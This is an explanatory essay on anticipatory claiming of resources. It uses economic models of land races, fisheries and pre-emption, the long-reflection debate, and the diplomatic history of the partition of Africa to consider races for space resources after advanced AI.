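# Land Rushes, Colonial Scrambles and Fishing Races as Models of Claiming Resources Early

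## What anticipatory claiming is and why it is raised about advanced AI

Anticipatory claiming means taking a resource, or asserting a right to it, before it is worth using. For example, a settler might fence a valley ten years before a railway reaches it, or a government might draw a border around a river basin that none of its officials has seen. Each uses money, time or soldiers now to claim something that would require less to claim later, if it were still available. Economists and historians have studied this behaviour mainly in land, minerals and fish. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss it in relation to outer space, because very capable AI might quickly bring asteroids, planets and eventually other stars within reach, before anyone has settled who should have them or what they should be used for.

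### Scarcity and rivals

People claim a resource early because they expect it to run out, or because they expect somebody in particular to take it. They often expect both, but the two reasons are worth distinguishing.

Someone who expects scarcity fears that the good plots will be taken, or that the fleet will land the last of the season's fish, and need not know the other takers or wish them ill. Someone who expects a rival can be just as anxious where there is plenty, because the fear may be about what the rival would do with the prize. A hostile power might control a port, or a neighbour might grow too strong to resist. Different news calms each of them. A settler who learns that there are more farms than applicants no longer needs to hurry, but a foreign minister who learns that Africa has many other river mouths may still want the one that a French gunboat is heading for.

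### First possession and the queue for tickets

Claiming early is an advantage only where the rules reward it. The rule of first possession does so most directly, by making whoever first takes hold of an unowned thing its owner. This is the traditional common-law rule, which the property-law textbook chapter *Allocation* sums up as "first in time is first in right".

The economist David Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) illustrates the problem with claiming early through a university that gives away tickets to a popular football game. Students arrive before dawn to hold a place in line. To use invented numbers, suppose a seat is worth $60 to a student beyond the cost of going to the game, and an hour of sleep or paid work is worth $15. The $60 is economic rent, which is what a resource yields beyond the cost of using it. The line is under open access, meaning that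 anyone may join and no one can exclude others, so a student who comes two hours early finds someone who came three hours early already in front. If enough students value the seats and their time this way, the line forms four hours ahead, and each winner has given up $60 worth of time for a $60 seat, even though coming early adds no seats to the stadium. Economists call this loss rent dissipation.

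If the university sold the seats for $60, the students would be no better off, but the university would have the money, whereas the hours students spend in line benefit no one. Haddock draws a similar contrast with a monopolised market, where a newcomer takes business from the existing firm but also lowers prices for buyers. A newcomer to the ticket line only makes everyone else arrive earlier. Formal models of such races predict how early people will start.

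First possession also leaves open what counts as taking possession. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 case, a New York court divided over whether a hunter owned a wild fox while in hot pursuit of it or only after catching it. Among whalers, the usual custom required a harpoon fixed in the whale, but for the aggressive sperm whale, the first crew to get a harpoon in kept its right for as long as it kept up the chase (Lueck and Miceli 2004, *Property Law*). The test matters for anticipatory claiming because, if a flag or a line on a map is enough, people can claim far more than they could hold, long before they have any use for it. A claim made by treaty, map or filing without control on the ground is called a paper claim.

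### Stocks and flows

*The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) bases its analysis of first possession on the difference between owning a lasting stock and capturing a flow from it. A settler who claims a farm also gets every future harvest, while a fisher who lands a cod gets only that fish. Either kind of rule could apply to bison, giving the whole living herd to the first person to claim it or a single animal to the first person to kill it. On the open plains, guarding a herd was too expensive, so hunters owned only the animals they shot.

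The waste also differs. People racing to claim a stock, such as land, spend too much too soon but leave the land unchanged. A contest over a flow, such as a fishery's catch, restarts every season and can damage the stock that produces the flow.

In the second case, let *f(x)* be the value of the catch that *x* boats bring in, and *w* the cost of running one boat. A sole owner of the fishery would add boats until the value of the last one's extra catch equalled its cost, so that *f′(x) = w*. Under open access, a newcomer considers the average catch, because that is what one more boat can expect to land. With many potential entrants, boats keep arriving until *f(x)/x = w*, where the total rent, *f(x) − wx*, is zero. For example, if *f(x) = 100x − x²* and *w = 60*, the sole owner runs 20 boats, lands fish worth 1,600 and clears 400. Open access brings in 40 boats, which land fish worth 2,400,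 equal to the total cost of running them.

Haddock thinks economists can overstate the distinction. People who race for land or fish waste effort for the same reason, and he accepts an older argument that in sea fisheries this wasted effort is a bigger loss than the depletion. He wrote in 1986, and that argument became harder to defend after 1992, when the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed and Canada closed the fishery.

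An asteroid or a star seems more like land than like fish, because one successful claim could supply metal or energy for as long as it lasted. A claimant would therefore need to be early only once to get most of the value.

### Africa, Oklahoma and the halibut season

European governments held roughly a tenth of Africa around 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. Most of the division on paper took place in the fifteen years or so after 1880.

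At noon on 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people raced into a tract of nearly two million acres in what is now Oklahoma, enough for some 12,000 farms of the standard 160 acres. A larger run followed in 1893. By 1901 the United States government had switched to a lottery.

The Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska is a clear example of a race for fish. Its season once lasted for months, but by the early 1990s boats were taking most of a year's catch in two or three openings of about a day each. In 1995 managers gave vessel owners individual shares of the catch.

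People already lived on the land in the first two cases. More than a hundred million Africans lived on the continent that Europeans divided. The Oklahoma tracts lay in Indian Territory, where the United States had earlier resettled Native nations, many by force, with promises that the land would stay theirs. The claimants were the ones who called this land "unclaimed". Haddock makes a similar point about the American interior, which was legally unowned only because the law did not recognise its earlier possessors as owners. Colonists could justify their claims with John Locke's theory that a person in the state of nature acquires land by working it. *Original Assignment of Private Property* explains that they could treat America as open to homesteading because they placed its inhabitants in that state. Haddock sees an older rule behind first possession, which he calls "mightiest possession",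 because a first possessor has a right only if someone strong enough will enforce it. The Normans, for example, took England even though they knew the Saxons had reached it before them.

The comparison with Africa and Oklahoma is about why people rushed to claim land when they could have waited. A rush for the asteroids would not repeat the dispossession in those places, because nobody lives on the asteroids, so far as anyone knows.

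### The long reflection

Timing matters because some philosophers want humanity to wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the risk of human extinction, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a plan in three phases. In the first, humanity reaches "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. In the second, which Ord calls the long reflection, it takes time to work out what it values. In the third, it commits to changes it cannot undo, such as settling other galaxies. Ord guesses that centuries or more of reflection would be worthwhile. Ordinary life would continue during this period, which he loosely compares to the Renaissance.

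William MacAskill, another philosopher, described the idea earlier and in bolder terms in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, while doing little to settle other stars. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill argues that people today are probably making moral mistakes as bad. A civilisation that spread now would take those mistakes with it. Waiting would seem to lose very little, since 10,000 years is one part in a hundred thousand of a billion-year future. MacAskill has since loosened the proposal. *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, which is a society on course for a very good future without having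 fixed on which one.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to the pause itself. He argues that small local choices constantly add up, without anyone deciding that they should, to changes that within a few decades are enormously difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this coordination should be called world government. The pause might also never end, because people raised in a static world of discussion would come to think it proper, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

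The best answer to this is to narrow the proposal. One commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum thread about the post, would allow any number of changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another reply there is that, with a high enough budget for undoing things, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, so the narrower rule would forbid little. Space may still be the easiest area to restrict, because a ban on claiming other star systems would interfere with almost nothing that people do today. Hanson also accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time.

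Hanson's objection is about governing a whole society's drift. But even if the pause covered only space, it would have to last despite each party's fear that others will claim first.

Ord's plan does not directly address that difficulty. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explains that the three phases describe what humanity would do if it acted as one agent. Asked whether market competition or deep disagreement might prevent the reflection, he says both worry him, then talks almost entirely about disagreement. He expects people to fight fiercely over the future once they see that they can carry out their visions of it, and he hopes for a quieter period beforehand in which they can think.

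MacAskill's calculation has a related weakness, which is that it measures the loss to humanity as a whole. By waiting ten thousand years, humanity may lose one part in a hundred thousand of what it could have had, but a single country or company that waits while another does not could lose everything it hoped to have.

A pause could fail in more than one way. Some parties would gladly wait and would move only because they doubted that everyone else was waiting, so inspection and early warning might keep them from moving. Others would rather go first whatever anyone else does, and they will wait only if someone can stop them or offer them something better. Within one country, a government can do both, for instance by taking title to the resource and auctioning it when it becomes useful. Between countries, as Haddock points out in a footnote, governments can compete with each other to take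 title.

When an interviewer raised race dynamics, MacAskill suggested dividing the universe in advance by giving each of ten billion people an equal portion, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. A guaranteed portion would remove the reason to hurry if people believed the guarantee, but MacAskill left open whether anyone could enforce it.

Anticipatory claiming is raised about advanced AI because AI could cause an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow once AI does the work of improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this could pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that would follow. That could leave no time for the quiet period Ord is counting on. But AI could also shorten the period needed. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending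 the proposal, argues that reflection with the help of AI might achieve more in a few years than people alone would in a thousand. A pause of five years is surely easier to keep than one of ten thousand, but the parties would have to keep it just when the resources had come within reach.

### Where evidence can come from

Nobody has attempted such a pause, so the evidence is indirect and of uneven quality. Economic models can show which assumptions make a race start too early and which ones stop it, but not that real claimants meet those assumptions. Diplomats' letters from the 1880s record what ministers said they feared when they acted, though a minister asking for money had reason to exaggerate the threat from a rival. Treaty texts and border maps can be used to check whether a new rule for claims changed what states did. Land registers show who got the farms and how the results of a lottery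 compared with those of a land run.

Fisheries provide the best evidence of cause and effect, because managers changed the rules for some fleets and left similar ones alone. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, but they use small stakes and volunteers or AI agents. The agreements on Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space come closest to the pause that Ord and MacAskill want, though for most of their history hardly anyone could have made money by breaking them. Forecasts about AI and space deal with advanced AI directly, but their reliability depends on the reasoning behind them.

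## Economic models: why a race to claim starts too early

As people move into a region, the rent that an empty plot of land could earn rises a little each year. Settling the plot takes a single outlay on clearing, fencing and a house. In 1968 the economist Yoram Barzel worked out when to make this kind of outlay, using inventions as his example, and showed that competition can lead people to make it so early that the gain disappears. In *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), Anderson and Hill argued that American homesteading had caused wasteful races of this sort.

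### The owner's date and the racers' date

*Property Rights and Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) sets out the problem for land. The land yields a yearly rent *x*, which grows at rate *g*. Settling it costs *C*, and people discount future income at rate *r*. The growth rate must be below the discount rate, or the land would be infinitely valuable. At the time of settlement, all future rent is worth *x/(r − g)*.

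A secure owner, whom nobody can displace, can compare settling now with settling a year later. Waiting gives up a year's rent, *x*, but saves a year's interest on the settling cost, *rC*. The owner therefore waits until *x = rC*.

Racers cannot wait that long, because someone else will have claimed the land. If one plans to settle on a date that would leave a surplus, another with the same costs can settle a day earlier and take nearly all of it. Racers keep moving the date earlier until the present value of future rent, *x/(r − g)*, equals the cost of settling, *C*, so *x = (r − g)C*.

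Suppose the land would yield $1 a year now, the rent grows at 3%, the discount rate is 5% and settling costs $100. The owner waits until the rent reaches $5, which takes about 53.6 years. The land is then worth $250, leaving $150 after the settling cost, which has a present value of about $10.3. Identical racers settle when the rent reaches $2, after about 23.1 years. The land is then worth $100, the same as the settling cost, so the winner gains nothing.

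The winner knowingly accepts a low return at first in exchange for higher rents later. In the first year it earns $2 on money that could have earned $5 elsewhere, and it earns less than $5 a year for three decades. The shortfall over those years uses up the whole surplus. At these rates, racers settle about 30.5 years too early whatever settling costs, because a change in *C* moves the race date and the best date by the same number of years.

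Haddock gets the same result for a farmer whose tools and labour earn 200 a year in the East. In the West their earnings would rise by ten a year and reach 200 in some future year, so the best plan is to move in that year. With a discount rate of 10%, competition leads someone to settle the western farm ten years sooner, when it yields only 100. Valued at the best date to move, the losses from those ten years total 1,100, which equals the total of all later gains.

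Suppose instead that the rent *x* stays at $1 a year, the discount rate *r* is still 5%, and the cost of settling, *C*, falls at a rate *c* of 20% a year. An owner waits until *x = (r + c)C*, when the cost has fallen to $4. Racers settle as soon as *x = rC*, when the cost is $20. They arrive only about eight years before the owner would, but they pay five times as much and again make no net gain. Rapid technical progress can therefore reduce how early racers arrive without reducing the waste.

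### Unequal claimants

Two identical racers are enough to destroy the whole surplus, but real claimants differ. Suppose the only rival would have to spend $150 to settle the plot, perhaps because it has further to travel. That rival breaks even when the rent reaches $3, in about 36.6 years. The claimant with lower costs needs to arrive only just before then, when it can spend $100 to settle land worth $150. It keeps about $8.0 in today's money, most of what a secure owner would have made. Lueck concluded in 1995 that races generally waste less when the claimants are more unequal.

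For a claimant whose own cost is $100, the results are:

| Rival's cost | Year of settlement | Gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 23.1 | $0 |
| $110 | 26.3 | $2.7 |
| $150 | 36.6 | $8.0 |
| $200 | 46.2 | $9.9 |
| $250 or more | 53.6 | $10.3 |

Once the rival's cost reaches *r/(r − g)* times the claimant's own, or two and a half times here, the rival no longer affects when the claimant acts. *Original Assignment of Private Property* points out that with more than two claimants, only the gap between the two lowest costs matters, so adding claimants with higher costs changes nothing.

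A claimant can also spend money to get its costs below its rivals', for instance by building better ships. If the rivals can copy the investment, they will all have equal costs again and will have spent the surplus on shipbuilding. Lueck and Miceli doubt that this usually happens, because talent and luck are hard to copy.

They also report the stronger result that if claimants know each other's costs, only the one with the lowest costs will enter, and it can take its time. This does not hold in the example above. A rival who needs $150 and knows that the cheaper claimant plans to wait until year 53.6 can settle in year 40, when the land is worth $166. The stronger result comes from models of contests such as patent races, where the work takes time and the leader may be able to see a challenger start and still finish first. It is therefore more likely to apply to a colony that takes twenty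 years to build than to a claim made by planting a flag.

These models measure how much a race wastes, not who gets the resource. A race wastes least when one party is so far ahead that nobody can challenge it, and that party then takes everything. People who worry about concentrated power may prefer a wasteful race between equals, or want neither.

### Paying with time and horses

In 1974 Barzel published a theory of rationing by waiting, as in a queue for football tickets. Suppose people queue for 100 plots worth $1,000 each. Of those who want a plot, 100 value a day of their time at less than $50, and the next person values it at $50. The wait has to reach 20 days to put that person off. The last person to get a plot values a day at almost $50, and so gives up time worth nearly $1,000. Someone who values a day at $10 gives up time worth $200 and is $800 better off.

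In a race, people spend money and time on fast horses, scouting trips and weeks of camping near the start. The marginal racer, for whom entering is only just worthwhile, again spends the whole value of the plot, while someone who already has a fast horse can keep part of it. The losers also spend money. If four identical people compete for each $1,000 plot, each has one chance in four of winning and will spend up to $250, so together they can still spend everything the plot is worth. Records of the Oklahoma land runs and the 1901 lottery allow a test of this reasoning.

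Arbatskaya, Mukhopadhaya and Rasmusen (2001) found in *The Parking Lot Problem* that even a slight shortage of a free good can wipe out its entire value. With 100 parking spaces and 100 similar drivers, nobody needs to come early, but one more driver can start a queue that uses up the value of all 100 spaces. They conclude that a planner who is unsure how many drivers will come should build considerably more spaces than the average number of drivers would need.

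### Sharing a stock with rivals

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call overfishing occurs because the sea yields no rent. In the earlier fishery example, rent disappears completely only if there are very many users and each ignores the harm to the rest. An owner with half the boats bears about half the harm from adding another.

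Under Lueck and Miceli's general condition for *n* equal users, *n* fleets in that fishery run a total of *40n/(n + 1)* boats. Two fleets run about 27 boats and make a combined profit of 356, compared with the sole owner's 400, while nine fleets run 36 boats and make 144. Competition reduces the surplus more in the race for land, where a single equal rival eliminates it, than in the fishery, where a second fleet reduces it by only 11%.

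Fishing this year also affects the fish available next year. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled this for two countries, at a time of frequent international disputes over fishing rights. The countries start a year with a stock *y* and catch *q₁* and *q₂*. The next year's stock is *(y − q₁ − q₂)^α*, where *α*, between 0 and 1, describes how the fish reproduce. Stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. Each country discounts next year's benefits by a factor *δ*. Its benefit rises with the logarithm of its catch, so extra fish matter less when it already has many.

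If the countries cooperate, together they catch a share *1 − αδ* of the stock each year. If each does what is best for itself given what the other does, each catches *(1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ)*. With *α* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.95, cooperating countries take 24% a year between them, while rivals take 19.4% each, or almost 39% together. Rivals take more because each knows that the other will catch part of whatever it leaves. Their stock settles at about 14% of its unfished level, compared with 33% under cooperation. The rivals end up landing about a third less fish every year, even though they take a larger share of the stock.

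News about the future can make this worse. *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) lets each country's demand change over time. Suppose one country's demand will double next year and stay at that level. By the paper's formulas, that country cuts its current catch from 19.4% of the stock to 10.7%, to save fish for when it will want them more. Its rival raises its catch from 19.4% to 21.4%, because the fish it leaves are now more likely to go to someone else. If they cooperated, both would cut back, from 12% each to 8.7%. The rival's larger catch is a small case of anticipatory claiming, since its present needs have not changed.

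Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, showed that under some conditions countries in the fish war can sustain the cooperative catch by threatening to return to heavy fishing if another country overfishes. The threat depends on another season to come, so it is much weaker against someone who takes a lasting asset once, because the others then have nothing left to withhold.

### Pre-emption between two firms

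Pre-emption means acting earlier than one would without a rival, so as to act first. The standard model comes from a 1985 article by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in which two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt earns extra profit until the second follows.

In earlier models, each firm committed to an adoption date, and the firm with the earlier date made more money. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms watch each other and react. The firm that would have adopted second now prefers to be first, so it moves slightly before its rival's date, and the rival has the same reason to move before that. The first adoption comes earlier and earlier until the high price of adopting early cancels the advantage of leading. The two firms then earn the same amount, although one adopts well before the other.

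The race for land works the same way, except that the loser gets nothing, so the winner's gain also falls to nothing. A consolation prize would lead racers to claim later. In the settling example, if whoever missed the plot were sure to receive something else worth $5 in today's money, identical racers would wait until about year 30 instead of year 23.1. The first few dollars of the prize add relatively little delay, but a prize of $10.3, as much as the plot is worth to a secure owner, would remove the race altogether.

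Fudenberg and Tirole also found that two firms may both wait when the gain from going first is small enough. Each knows that if it adopts, the other will follow at once, so it would pay the high early price for almost no lead. This reason to wait disappears when the first possessor can exclude everyone else, because the second firm can no longer follow.

Later models include cases where being second is better. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, study two firms entering a growing market, where an imitator's costs can differ from the innovator's. The firms either race to enter first or fight a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to go first. A war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe outcomes in which one firm enters early with a poor product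 and the other makes more money by entering later with a better one. A pioneer in space might similarly spend money finding out which methods fail. Its rivals would then have a reason to let it go first, unless its claim covered the places where they hoped to apply those lessons.

### When settling early is worth the waste

In all of these examples a secure owner would have waited, and the early arrival is pure loss. The economist Douglas Allen argued in a 1991 article that this comparison doesn't fit the American West, because the United States government was not a secure owner. Native nations lived on the land, other powers might contest it, and holding it with soldiers would have been expensive. Giving farms to settlers who hurried west filled the land with people who would defend it themselves.

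The 1862 Homestead Act offered 160 acres for a small fee to anyone who lived on the land for five years. *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (Allen 2019) extends the argument to the land grants that Congress made to railway companies in the same year. Allen accepts that both policies rushed construction and settlement, which destroyed at least part of the land's value. But he argues that the rush turned a tenuous claim into real ownership, which allowed the government to sell other land later. He tested this with newly digitised records of homesteads, railways and cash sales.

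The effect of insecurity is easy to add to the settling model. Suppose a rival may take the land for good at any time before somebody settles it, at a rate of *h* a year, and that settlement ends the danger. The owner should now settle when

*x = C(r − g)(r + h)/(r − g + h)*.

With the same numbers as before, a risk of 1% a year brings the best date forward from year 53.6 to about year 46, and a risk of 5% brings it to year 35. As the risk becomes very large, the date approaches year 23.1, when identical racers would settle. An owner who fears losing everything therefore has good reason to behave much like a racer, and does. How much of a historical rush was wasteful depends on how real the danger was, which we cannot tell from settlement dates alone.

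Allen and Leonard give the latest and fullest version of this defence in *Why the Rush?* (2026). They argue that homesteading established American sovereignty over the frontier without military force. That is hard to accept as a description of the whole process, because the army had forced Native nations off much of the land before the homesteaders came. It is more plausible to claim only that, once the government had the land, using settlers to keep it was cheaper than using garrisons.

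Allen also counts gains and losses for only one government. The security that the United States gained was lost by others, and Allen does not count the Native nations' losses against the policy. If several governments reason in the same way, each will rush settlers to the frontier to claim it before the others do, and together they may lose as much as rival farmers do. Early settlement can still be the best choice available to a single claimant, but that is a poor argument against an agreement that would secure everyone's claims without early settlement.

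### Rules that claimants make for themselves

Claimants sometimes act to stop the waste before a government does. In *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights*, Alston, Harris and Mueller (2009) compare nineteenth-century frontiers in Australia, Brazil and the United States, where settlers arrived before the state could enforce property rights. While land was plentiful, newcomers often respected existing claims out of custom. As land became scarcer, settlers formed clubs that recorded members' claims and kept outsiders away. These clubs were more likely to form among small groups of similar people who lived close together and shared the same customs.

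It also helped if members needed each other for other things. Settlers in Australia and the United States had other reasons to organise, and their informal rights emerged fairly peacefully. In Brazil, claimants had fewer tasks to share, and they relied more on violence or hired others to enforce their claims. Clubs everywhere came under strain as newcomers became more numerous and varied. Members then asked the government for formal titles, but officials who had other supporters to please might give the titles to somebody else. Alston and colleagues found that the danger of violence grew the longer a government took to enforce a title after granting it.

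Clubs often chose rules that took little effort or expense to follow. In *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, Anderson and Hill (1981) contrast these rules with the Homestead Act. The American clubs generally set no limit on acreage and did not require needless improvements, and some did not even require members to live on their claims. The Act and its later revisions led people to plough land that was better for grazing and to plant trees where they grew badly. Anderson and Hill's explanation is that club members, who made their own rules, would keep whatever those rules saved, whereas legislators and officials would not.

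Their other main example is the North Sea in the 1960s, where countries had already agreed that open access would be wasteful. Britain gave companies exclusive rights to search for oil in particular blocks, but it awarded the blocks to those that promised to drill the most, and the minister responsible told some applicants that their plans were inadequate. Exclusive rights therefore did not prevent the waste, because companies still had to drill too much and too soon to win a block. If Britain had auctioned the blocks, companies would have competed by offering money to the Treasury instead.

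The North Sea case is relevant to any rule that requires people to use a resource in order to own it. Such a rule prevents them from claiming more than they can work, but it also forces them to start before the work is profitable.

### When the models predict no race

If neither the rent nor the cost of settling changes, *r − g* equals *r*, and the owner and the racers settle at the same time. Land worth having is then already occupied, and nobody has a reason to take the rest. People claim a resource too early only if they expect it to become more valuable or easier to reach.

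A race also doesn't start when one claimant's costs are far lower than everyone else's. Nor does it start when the resource is clearly plentiful, but only if people would otherwise compete out of fear of scarcity rather than fear of a particular rival.

Cheap paper claims can let people own land before they use it. In the settling example, suppose the first person to file a $1 claim gets a title that everybody honours. That person can file today, leave the land empty until year 53.6 and keep about $9.3 of the $10.3. Lueck and Miceli think the law often works this way, recognising possession at low cost before a race begins. The arrangement works only if nobody can buy a better chance of filing first, because claimants would otherwise compete to do so. It also doesn't make the result fair, and a claimant who rejects the register can still send settlers.

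Searching can also be useful in itself. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water claims in the American West, finds no reason why even a rush would be wasteful, provided that searching showed how good each site was and others recognised the claims. Haddock accepts first possession for things that nobody can describe until someone finds them, such as inventions, though he would limit how long the right lasts. But he thinks first possession is especially wasteful for resources that people knew about long before they could use them, such as the floor of the North Sea and the Moon's surface.

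A time limit can also help with land. In the settling example, a title that lasted about 25.5 years would not be worth $100 until the rent reached $5. Identical racers would therefore wait until year 53.6 to settle, and the rents after the title expired would go to whoever the law named as the next owner. But a government would need to know the growth rate and the settling cost to set the right term. A holder near the end of the term would also have little reason to look after the land.

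The most general remedy is to assign the resource before anyone races for it. A government that holds an undisputed title can auction the plot. In year 20 bidders would pay up to about $28 for it, and the winner could leave it empty for another 33 years. Guaranteed portions, as MacAskill suggests, could have the same effect on timing. The assignment has to come before year 23.1, when the racers would break even and one of them would settle the plot.

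## Diplomatic records: how rivals' moves sped up the partition of Africa

By 1914 European governments had claimed all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia. Estimates of how much they held when the scramble began range from a tenth to a fifth of the continent. The German geographer Alexander Supan gave the lower figure in a 1906 book, which put their share at 10.8% in 1876 and 90.4% in 1900. INCOIS's *Colonial expansion 1876*, a web page from an Indian oceanographic centre, repeats both numbers. The higher figure is consistent with *L'Afrique face au défi colonial*, in which the Ghanaian historian Albert Adu Boahen wrote that African kings, queens and heads of clans still governed about 80% of the continent in 1880. Macmillan's *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*, a textbook chapter, puts European control at barely 20% in 1880 and over 90% by 1914. Some of the difference between the estimates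 may come from places such as Ottoman Tripoli and the Orange Free State, which neither African rulers nor European governments held.

The later figures include a great deal of land that Europeans had only claimed. Mackenzie, in *The Partition of Africa, 1880–1900*, describes how the statistics fascinated writers in 1893, when more than ten million square miles had passed to Europe in little more than a decade. That year France was still fighting for the upper Niger, and Britain had not yet attacked the Sokoto Caliphate in what is now northern Nigeria. The English economist J. A. Hobson, who listed the new possessions in *The Measure of Imperialism*, warned that partitions made on paper were often obscure and that some of the population figures were highly speculative.

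### What had made the interior reachable

Malaria had kept most Europeans on the coast. Before the mid-nineteenth century, an estimated 250 to 500 of every 1,000 Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa died, according to *The Partitioning of Africa* (Bolt, 2016). Deaths fell substantially after travellers began taking quinine in the 1840s. Steamships made it cheaper to carry palm oil and groundnuts to Europe, and they could take soldiers up the larger rivers. Telegraph cables let ministers hear from the coast and reply sooner. European troops had breech-loading rifles, which fired about ten times as fast as the muskets in most African armouries, according to UNESCO's *General History of Africa*.

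These inventions explain why partition was possible in 1880 but not in 1830. They do much less to explain why it began around 1880 rather than ten or twenty years earlier or later. Quinine had already been in use for four decades, and Hiram Maxim built his machine gun only in the mid-1880s, after the race for the Congo had started. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*, accept that cheaper conquest made the scramble feasible, but not that it made the scramble desirable.

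Technology also put the European powers in a position like that of settlers racing for a plot. Any European government could buy quinine, steamers and rifles, so the interior became easier to reach for all of them at about the same time, and none had a large enough lead to wait safely.

### The Congo and the upper Niger, 1876 to 1884

In 1876 King Leopold II of Belgium invited geographers and explorers to Brussels and founded an association to open up central Africa. Three years later he hired the journalist and explorer Henry Morton Stanley to work for him on the Congo. Leopold wanted what he called "a piece of that magnificent African cake". He was convinced that Belgium's economy would one day depend on overseas markets, but Belgium had almost no trade on the Congo to protect. Portugal, which had received its invitation to Brussels as an afterthought, responded by sending out a flurry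 of expeditions. By 1880 it had annexed estates in Mozambique that Afro-Portuguese families had been running more or less independently.

Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, a naval officer in French service, reached the Congo from the north while Stanley was still building a road from the coast. In 1880 the Makoko, ruler of the Bateke, signed a treaty with Brazza that France took as a grant of sovereignty. The treaty covered a site beside the wide pool where the river becomes navigable for about a thousand miles. When Stanley arrived there in 1881, he found a Senegalese sergeant guarding a French flag.

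France took two years to decide what to do with the treaty, which parliament ratified in November 1882. France had hardly any trade there either. The senator who reported on the bill argued that no other nation was as well placed to enter these fertile regions, and that Brazza had found a new route into them. Leopold responded by having his agents collect treaties that gave him sovereignty as well as trade, and he told them to keep the texts short and have them grant everything in a couple of articles. Britain feared that France would charge heavy customs duties at the mouth of the river, so in February 1884 it signed a treaty recognising Portugal's old claim to the area. It abandoned the treaty when other powers and British merchants objected.

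Leopold claimed the Congo before anyone knew what would make it profitable. It lost money until the 1890s, when bicycle and car tyres created a huge demand for rubber and his officials forced Africans to collect it, with great loss of life.

France had already begun to move on the upper Niger. In *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa*, Newbury and Kanya-Forstner (1969) date the change in policy to 1879–80, when the government in Paris became willing to pay for territory as well as trade. In 1876 the ministry responsible for colonies had told the governor of Senegal that France was rebuilding its strength after its defeat by Germany and could not take on expensive commitments abroad. By early 1878 an official there wrote that British approaches to Segu, a state on the Niger, had increased the ministry's attention to the region. In 1880 two ministers, Charles de Freycinet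 and Admiral Jean Jauréguiberry, sought money for a railway from Senegal towards the Niger. A deputy assured the budget committee that the trade of the western Sudan, the belt of grassland south of the Sahara, was worth 300 million francs a year. Frankema and colleagues write that French hopes of wealth there, especially gold, had grown to mythical proportions.

In his report of October 1881, Captain Joseph Gallieni was unusually frank about the purpose of the treaty he had negotiated with the sultan of Segu. He expected it to last only until France was established on the Niger. Meanwhile, he wrote, it would fend off the British and lull the sultan's suspicions. Gallieni was writing for his superiors, so he had less reason to disguise his motives than a minister addressing parliament. Early in 1883, rumours that the British were advancing towards Timbuktu contributed to a decision to put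 French gunboats on the Niger.

Britain had no serious plan to conquer the upper Niger, so France was partly reacting to a rumour. It may also have overestimated what the region was worth. When claimants disagree about a resource's value, the most optimistic one is willing to go first, and the others must then act or lose the chance, even if their own lower estimates are more accurate.

### Egypt and the German protectorates

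Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 mainly to protect existing interests rather than to claim new resources early. British ships already used the Suez Canal to reach India, and European investors held Egyptian government bonds. Ministers feared that a nationalist movement in the Egyptian army would endanger both, and that France would take charge if Britain did not. They had not settled on a plan. *Europe and Africa* quotes a letter from that May in which the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, wrote that Britain wished to stay free to consider every form of intervention and choose the least inconvenient. France refused to join the invasion and then resented the British for staying, so Germany could now offer its support to either side.

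The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had little enthusiasm for colonies, but he later recalled asking himself how he could tell enterprising merchants that Germany was too weak to protect them. One of these merchants, Adolf Lüderitz of Bremen, bought a stretch of coast in what is now Namibia from a Nama ruler, Joseph Fredericks, in 1883. Britain had repeatedly told Germany that it took no responsibility for the region outside the enclave of Walvis Bay. But when Germany asked whether Britain claimed the rest, the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied in November 1883 that a foreign claim anywhere between Portuguese Angola and the Cape Colony would infringe Britain's legitimate rights. Bismarck put Lüderitz's land under German protection in April 1884. The land had little use at the time, and prospectors did not find diamonds there until 1908.

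That summer Bismarck sent the explorer Gustav Nachtigal along the west coast in a gunboat. In early July Nachtigal signed a treaty in Togo, which he knew was outside the area he had permission to visit. He said local rulers had asked for protection against the British and that German traders needed it, according to King's Collections' *Togoland treaty*. Nachtigal then sailed to the Cameroon River, where the Duala kings Bell and Akwa had signed a treaty with agents of two Hamburg trading firms on 12 July. He raised the German flag there on the 14th.

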